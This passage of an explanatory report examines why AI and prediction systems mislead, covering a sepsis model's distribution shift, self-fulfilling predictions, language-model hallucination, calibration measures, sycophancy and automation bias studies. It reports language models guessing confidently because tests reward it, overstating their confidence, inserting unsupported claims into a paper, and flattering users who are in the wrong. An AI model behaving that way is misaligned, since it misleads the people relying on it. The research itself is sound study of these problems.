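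Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is now used on. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example of its possible effects. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic, an American medical records company, developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

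The poor results mentioned earlier come from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

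The evaluation also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63 in Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

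Distribution shift explains part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The choice of label also mattered. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

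Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC was higher than the first version's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

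The differences between sites remained large. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A patient with a score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The model's measured performance also depends on how results are counted. At Emory the AUC was 0.90 when each patient's stay counted once, but 0.76 when every score, recalculated every 15 minutes, counted separately. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores in that period. This removed 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also could not show whether the new version saves lives.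 Even so, the case for replacing the first version is strong, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

Cases can change over time within a single hospital as well. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes a University of Pennsylvania tool that predicts which cancer patients may die soon, to remind doctors to discuss their wishes with them. During the covid-19 pandemic, its performance dropped by 7 percentage points, and according to the researcher who led the study, it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A routine check revealed the problem, but the researcher says many institutions make no such checks. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study that found some decline over time in 91 percent of 128 model-dataset pairs, though it warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that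 will get worse.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A system can also cause distribution shift itself. The general term for this is *performative prediction*. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a prediction may bring about the outcome it forecasts or help to prevent it. Both effects make later accuracy measurements misleading.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

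Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When everyone is treated, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, the second group goes untreated and only 30 of them survive that long. The policy leads to 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

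A useful model can appear to get worse in the same way. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that treating the high-risk group reduces its heart attacks to 15. The model has helped prevent 25 heart attacks, but its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

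van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, in which a model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are messier, so the results establish that accuracy can mislead, not how often it does. In the same setting they prove that if a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after its introduction, it has not changed any treatment that affects the outcome.

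Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies a machine that oxygenates the blood to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. A transplant patient with a predicted chance of 9 percent does not get the machine and dies. After several such deaths, an updated model puts the chance for similar patients at 0 percent. Improvements in the machine might have saved some of them, but the new data can't show this because they include no similar patients who were treated.

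Policing has a similar loop. Officers record crime where they patrol, so a system trained on their records may send them back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to show that this can continue regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. The paper also shows that changing the data fed into the system can prevent the loop.

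van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that feedback might partly explain weak results such as those for the first sepsis model, since successful treatment would turn correct alerts into apparent false alarms. The later comparison gives some reason to doubt that this was the main problem. In that study the second version triggered the alerts while the first ran unseen in the background, and the first still ranked patients less well. The comparison has a flaw of its own, however. It counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert from the second version could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

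A more direct test is to give some randomly chosen doctors or hospital units access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend this, although these trials can be slow and expensive.

### Why language models guess

Language models are prone to a different error, often called hallucination, in which they produce a fluent, specific statement that is false. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

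Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a birthday never appears in the text, the model has no basis for distinguishing the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which matches the statistics of its training text well will make errors on facts like these, even if the text is free of errors.

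"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links writing to a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to do the sorting, so a model must make errors in writing when the sorting is hard. The error rate in writing is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training data gives a more concrete estimate, because it indicates how many other facts never appeared. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

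Some errors have other causes and are easier to fix. One model, asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model that works through problems step by step spelled the word out and reliably found the single D.

The second stage, post-training, is meant to reduce falsehoods, but the tests that developers try to do well on reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

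One proposal is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for withholding an answer, and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, this is the same threshold rule as before, with a loss of 9 points for giving a wrong answer and 1 point for withholding a right one.

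The argument explains why tests reward guessing, but it does not measure how much less models would guess if the tests changed. Human preferences may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training can reward inventing a plausible answer over admitting ignorance.

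Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because the proof concerns a model that has to answer everything. The database system would never invent a fact such as a birthday, but it would be little use for most of what people ask.

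An answer also depends on choices made around the model. The prompt includes the user's question and often instructions from the company that runs the service, which the user may never see. If those instructions ask for a best guess, the appropriate answer is different than if they penalise mistakes. With retrieval, a program searches for documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, so the answer can be only as complete as what the search found. Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis covers such systems too, because a guess still scores higher than an admission of ignorance when the search finds nothing useful.

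Default settings determine which model answers, whether it searches, and how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The choice of model alone can change the output considerably. When Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave two GPT models the same table of pension products, one produced an aggressive portfolio and the other a conservative one. Even a single application can be inconsistent, as Scientific American reports of a tool for finding research on DNA variants, which gave different results when a hospital team asked it the same question several times in a short period.

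### What a reader can notice

An attentive reader could spot signs of some of these errors, but detecting others requires outside data or information from the builder.

| Source of error | What a reader could notice | What the output alone does not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The name of the predicted outcome, if the builder states it | How far that outcome differs from what the reader wants to know |
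| Threshold | A score close to the cut-off, if the screen shows both | Which costs the cut-off implies, and who chose them |
| Rebalanced training data | Over many cases, fewer true ones than the scores imply | The base rate that the scores assume |
| Model multiplicity | Conflicting results, if the builder shows several models | Whether an equally accurate model would reverse this prediction |
| Underspecification | Strange results on a new kind of case | How another copy with the same test results would behave |
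| Distribution shift | A new camera, patient group or period, or a rise in false alarms | How much accuracy has changed, and which cases the system now misses |
| Feedback | That people act on the predictions | What would have happened if nobody had acted |
| Guessing by a language model | Different answers to a repeated question, or a cited source that does not exist | Whether a fluent statement rests on evidence or on a guess |
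| Prompt, retrieval and defaults | The user's own wording and any passages the answer cites | Hidden instructions, documents the search missed, and what another model would have answered |

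## How an output conveys confidence, and how readers take it

People can seldom inspect the labels, data or settings behind an output, so they judge it partly by how sure it seems. An output can convey certainty through a percentage, a word such as "likely", or just fluent prose that expresses no doubt. The advantage of a percentage is that anyone with enough recorded outcomes can check it.

### Checking a stated probability

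A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 cases it gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true. To test this, an evaluator sorts cases into bands by stated probability and compares the average stated probability in each band with the share of its cases that were true. The invented results below cover 1,000 cases.

| Stated probability | Cases | Average stated | True cases | Share true | Gap in points | Cases × gap |
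|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 300 | 5% | 24 | 8% | 3 | 900 |
| 10–20% | 200 | 15% | 36 | 18% | 3 | 600 |
| 20–30% | 120 | 25% | 30 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 30–40% | 80 | 35% | 28 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 40–50% | 60 | 45% | 24 | 40% | 5 | 300 |
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 25 | 50% | 5 | 250 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 27 | 54% | 11 | 550 |
| 70–80% | 50 | 75% | 31 | 62% | 13 | 650 |
| 80–90% | 50 | 85% | 35 | 70% | 15 | 750 |
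| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 30 | 75% | 20 | 800 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |average stated probability − share true|.

The last column adds up to 4,800, so the ECE is 4,800 ÷ 1,000 = 4.8 percentage points, or 0.048. Even with an ECE this small, a reader who acts only on scores above 90 percent will be wrong a quarter of the time.

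The ECE also depends on how the cases are divided into bands. Across all 1,000 cases, the average stated probability is 30.8 percent and 29 percent of the cases are true, so a single band would give an ECE of only 1.8 points. Scores that are too low at the bottom would cancel out scores that are too high at the top. A system that gave every case a probability of 29 percent would have an ECE of zero but would not help readers tell true cases from false ones.

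ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a true case counted as 1 and a false one as 0. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower is better, and only the first part depends on what the forecaster states, so honesty gives the best result. The second part shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, which means that the score rewards knowledge as well as calibration.

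### When the number disappears

Even a perfectly calibrated system can mislead if readers never see its probabilities. Suppose someone corrects the tool above so that every percentage is right. About 178 of the 240 cases above 50 percent, or 74 percent, are then true. If the screen shows only "high risk", a case at 55 percent looks the same as one at 95 percent. At the 90.9 percent threshold from the student example, an adviser should act on the second case but not the first, and cannot tell which is which. A bare answer with no label removes even the hint of doubt that "high risk" gives.

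A reply can sound equally confident throughout even when some parts are less reliable than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Fable 5 was used to help prepare the paper itself. The model produced accurate tables of results along with three unsupported claims about the paper's design, with no obvious change of tone. This was a single exchange, so it does not show how often this happens.

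### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model's internal probability is the weight it gives to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the weights on A, B, C and D. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the weight it gives to "true". Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "I am 90 percent sure", and it need not match the internal probability. Inferred confidence is what a reader concludes from the reply. Most users don't see the internal probability, and often they see no stated confidence.

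Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a model's internal confidence in its answers and the confidence people infer from reading them. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the multiple-choice answers, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions.

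The researchers used the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. It was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, but between 0.59 and 0.60 for people reading the usual explanations, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about their errors that readers did not get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which readers had no way to know.

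A second experiment varied the wording ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") and the length of the explanation. Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of certainty. The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that chance could explain.

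Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. For these, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however; knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to readers who don't have a better one.

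### How well recent models judge themselves

In a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found an average stated confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked for a person's age at death and for the chance that the guess would fall within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated chance was 34.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent from life tables. Models built to reason step by step were much better calibrated on this task, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence would not correct the overall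 pattern, because it would make the models even more underconfident on easy questions.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its score of 0.103 equals that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) offers a clearer example of skill without calibration. In its test of filling gaps in proofs, Gemini 3 was the second-best performer but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2.

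Overconfidence can be far larger on problems at the edge of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7 percent chance of settling each one, but it settled nine (10.3 percent), with computer-checked proofs. It was overconfident in every confidence band, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 51.3 points is almost exactly the difference between its average stated chance and its success rate.

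The model's estimates were still useful for ranking. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems without believing the percentages. But the design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of the problems a model rates highest will include many whose chances it has overrated. Its estimates might be less inflated for problems chosen by someone else.

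Sánchez tested six models as agents on 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each. Given only the documents that held the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol always stated at least 90 percent confidence, averaging 98.5 percent, but was right 82.9 percent of the time. When Fable 5 stated at least 90 percent confidence, its stated confidence averaged 94.5 percent and it was right 94.8 percent of the time. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy on answers with at least 90 percent confidence fell to 88.9 percent, while its confidence barely changed. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were.

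A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, scores models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was only 4 percent. A low share does not show knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a share of zero.

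A wrong answer on this test is not always a failure of self-assessment. A correct answer gains one point and an error loses one, so by the formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed, it is worthwhile to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50 percent. Models have improved quickly on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, and the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

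### When a system declines to advise

If a system sometimes withholds advice, people may trust its remaining advice more, or they may feel let down. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people, who each made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen tasks, showing "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. On the last two tasks, everybody received a recommendation to change their answer, and the researchers counted how many did.

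Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3 percent accepted the advice when the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2 percent when it had always advised. Among the others, slightly fewer accepted the advice when the AI had sometimes abstained (68.1 percent) than when it had always advised (73.4 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a fall in acceptance of advice more than it raised acceptance. On questions they had first answered wrongly, the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention (60.6 and 56.7 percent). Afterwards the rate was 67.2 percent with abstention and 41.4 percent without it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another, and the experts did report less mental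 strain when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that reduced strain accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

All the advice in the experiment was correct, so the result shows that abstention can reduce underreliance among confident people, but not whether it would also lead them to follow more wrong advice. The AI also withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would give advice when its input was likely to help. A system that withheld advice when its confidence was low would give users information that these participants did not get.

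### Agreement that looks like an independent opinion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much, raises trust for a reason that has little to do with how certain the reply sounds. Suppose a person has an even chance of being right in a quarrel. If an adviser sides with 80 percent of people who are right and 20 percent of people who are wrong, that adviser's agreement raises the chance to 80 percent. If a second adviser sides with 95 percent of people who are right and 90 percent of people who are wrong, agreement raises it only to 51 percent. Anyone who mistakes the second adviser for the first will become much too sure of being right.

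*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either validated or criticised their behaviour. Those who received validation rated themselves about 25 percent higher on being in the right, were about 10 percent less willing to make amends, and trusted the model more. Participants often called the validating models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in another experiment the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser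 as more objective. Labelling a reply as written by an AI lowered trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

These experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Either way, people preferred the validating replies, so a developer who trains models on users' ratings has a reason to produce more of them.

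### What developers ask for, and the price of hedging

Developers have written down aims that address most of these problems. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it, but wants Claude to avoid flattery and support independent thinking. In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking does not show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it does not settle how sure a model should be before it answers. OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users or encourage emotional dependence. In a draft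 code from September 2026, Microsoft puts human control above finishing a task, but it had not yet used the draft in training.

Testing is needed to show whether models meet such aims. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company treats calibration as part of honesty and that the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly all of the company's own honesty tests. In Sánchez's outside test, Fable 5 came fairly close to Anthropic's aim, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell well short of OpenAI's. That test had only 41 questions, all from one field, so it does not establish how either model behaves elsewhere.

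More hedging does not necessarily help readers. Michael and colleagues note that ChatGPT carries a standing warning that it can make mistakes. The warning is true, but because it is the same for every answer, it cannot help users decide which ones to check. Adding "I may be wrong" to every reply would have the same problem, and users would have good reason to stop reading it. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the wording helped readers when it varied with the model's internal probability.

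ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard too little confidence as preferable to too much in most uses. That depends on what the user stands to lose. If a model states 70 percent for answers that are right 95 percent of the time, a doctor who needs 90 percent certainty before acting will reject all of them, and 95 in every 100 of those rejections will be mistakes.

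## Why people accept wrong recommendations, and how this is measured

People sometimes follow a wrong output because it seems more certain than it is, or even when better evidence is on the same screen. Experiments have traced this to habits of attention and the effort of checking, and some of the behaviour is more sensible than it first appears.

### Alerts that replace looking

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target and pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half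 had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not announce it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

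These students underestimated the aid, on average putting its reliability at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. People can therefore underestimate a system's overall reliability and still rely on it when they should not. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that they used its messages in place of their own search. In a second experiment, adding a co-pilot to watch the same screen did not measurably reduce either kind of error.

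According to the NASA report, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aid failed on 12 events, and on those, students with it gave about six fewer correct responses. On the other 88, they gave about 11 more. The 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events but not of all 100.

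### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and most forms of automation bias come from how people allocate attention. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined this with engineering students supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. The students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings.

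On average, the students opened more than 90 percent of the readings they needed, yet up to half of those with an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 who accepted it, seven had not opened every necessary reading. The other 11 had, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings did not fit, unlike those who missed it. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

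A second experiment tested this with 88 students, stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a log of which screens a person opened is weak evidence that the person really checked.

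Seeing the aid fail made students less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 who had already seen a failure accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no detectable difference, but an afternoon's laboratory experiment cannot show the effect of years of reliable service.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Researchers can measure the pull of advice by asking for an estimate before and after people see it:

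weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a university adviser puts a student's risk of dropping out at 20 percent, sees a model's figure of 50 percent and settles on 30 percent. The weight of advice is the adviser's 10-point shift divided by the 30-point gap between the adviser's first estimate and the model's figure, or one third. A weight of 0 means the adviser ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the adviser adopted its figure. The measure does not show whether the adviser was right to give the model that much weight.

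*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2006 review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. In those studies people anchored on their own first answer. Someone who sees a system's figure first has no answer of their own, so they are more likely to anchor on the system's. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same advice to some people before they answer and to others afterwards.

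### When a check is worth its cost

In the life-support experiment, students checked simple and moderately complex faults almost completely. They checked less thoroughly when they had to intervene in the system and watch the effects, especially with the most automated aid. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of a check against its likely benefit.

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss from following it when it is wrong, and c the cost of a check that would always reveal the error. Checking is worthwhile when

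c < p × L.

If the check catches only a share d of the errors, the right-hand side becomes p × d × L. Skipping the check is sensible when checking costs more than that.

In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose a check costs 30, needless support costs 100 and missing a coming dropout costs 1,000. A flag is wrong 53 percent of the time, so accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of 53, and a check is worthwhile. An unflagged case is wrong only 2.4 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 24, less than the cost of a check, and the university should skip it. The university will then overlook 20 true cases, which count as omission errors even though checking every unflagged case would cost more overall.

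Following a wrong output is therefore not a bias if the person had good reason to expect it to be right, had no evidence against it, and could expect a check to prevent too little harm to justify the time and effort. The relevant chance of error is the one in that particular case, which may be much higher than the system's average.

Most of the commission errors in the flight experiment fail this test, because a glance at the gauges or map would have revealed them. There is little sign that students with the aid used any attention they saved by not watching the gauges to control the joystick, since they did not follow the target measurably better than the others and rated the task as equally difficult.

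The calculation also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. An official who accepts a flag without checking it saves five minutes, but if the flag is wrong, the person flagged bears most of the loss. Skipping the check may therefore suit the official and still be a bad policy for the institution.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person delegates one step, for example to a calculator, but keeps reasoning. Psychologists often divide thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3.

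The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. People who could consult it did so on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

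People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Because the chatbot's answer was chosen at random, its wrong answers must have led people to miss some solutions they would otherwise have found. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent.

Averaged over both settings, however, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent, slightly more than people working alone. The chatbot was right half the time, which did them no harm overall because people working alone were right less than half the time. They also did not know that the researchers had made the chatbot err so often. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a system may be statistically better than the person who defers to it. The rates at which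 people followed the chatbot also don't measure how hard they thought first, because someone who struggled with a puzzle before asking counts the same as someone who asked at once.

In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. In the third, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

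According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), at Shaw and Nave's own university, the theory is that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with seven puzzles and a chat window on the same screen cannot support such a broad claim.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether participants declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. Everyone received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that are largely absent from online text, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers counted blank or nonsensical replies as "I don't know".

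In Study 1a, one group could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b and the later studies used recorded wrong answers. Study 2 added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In Study 3, paid participants saw a reminder of these amounts before every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

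| Study | People | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
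| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

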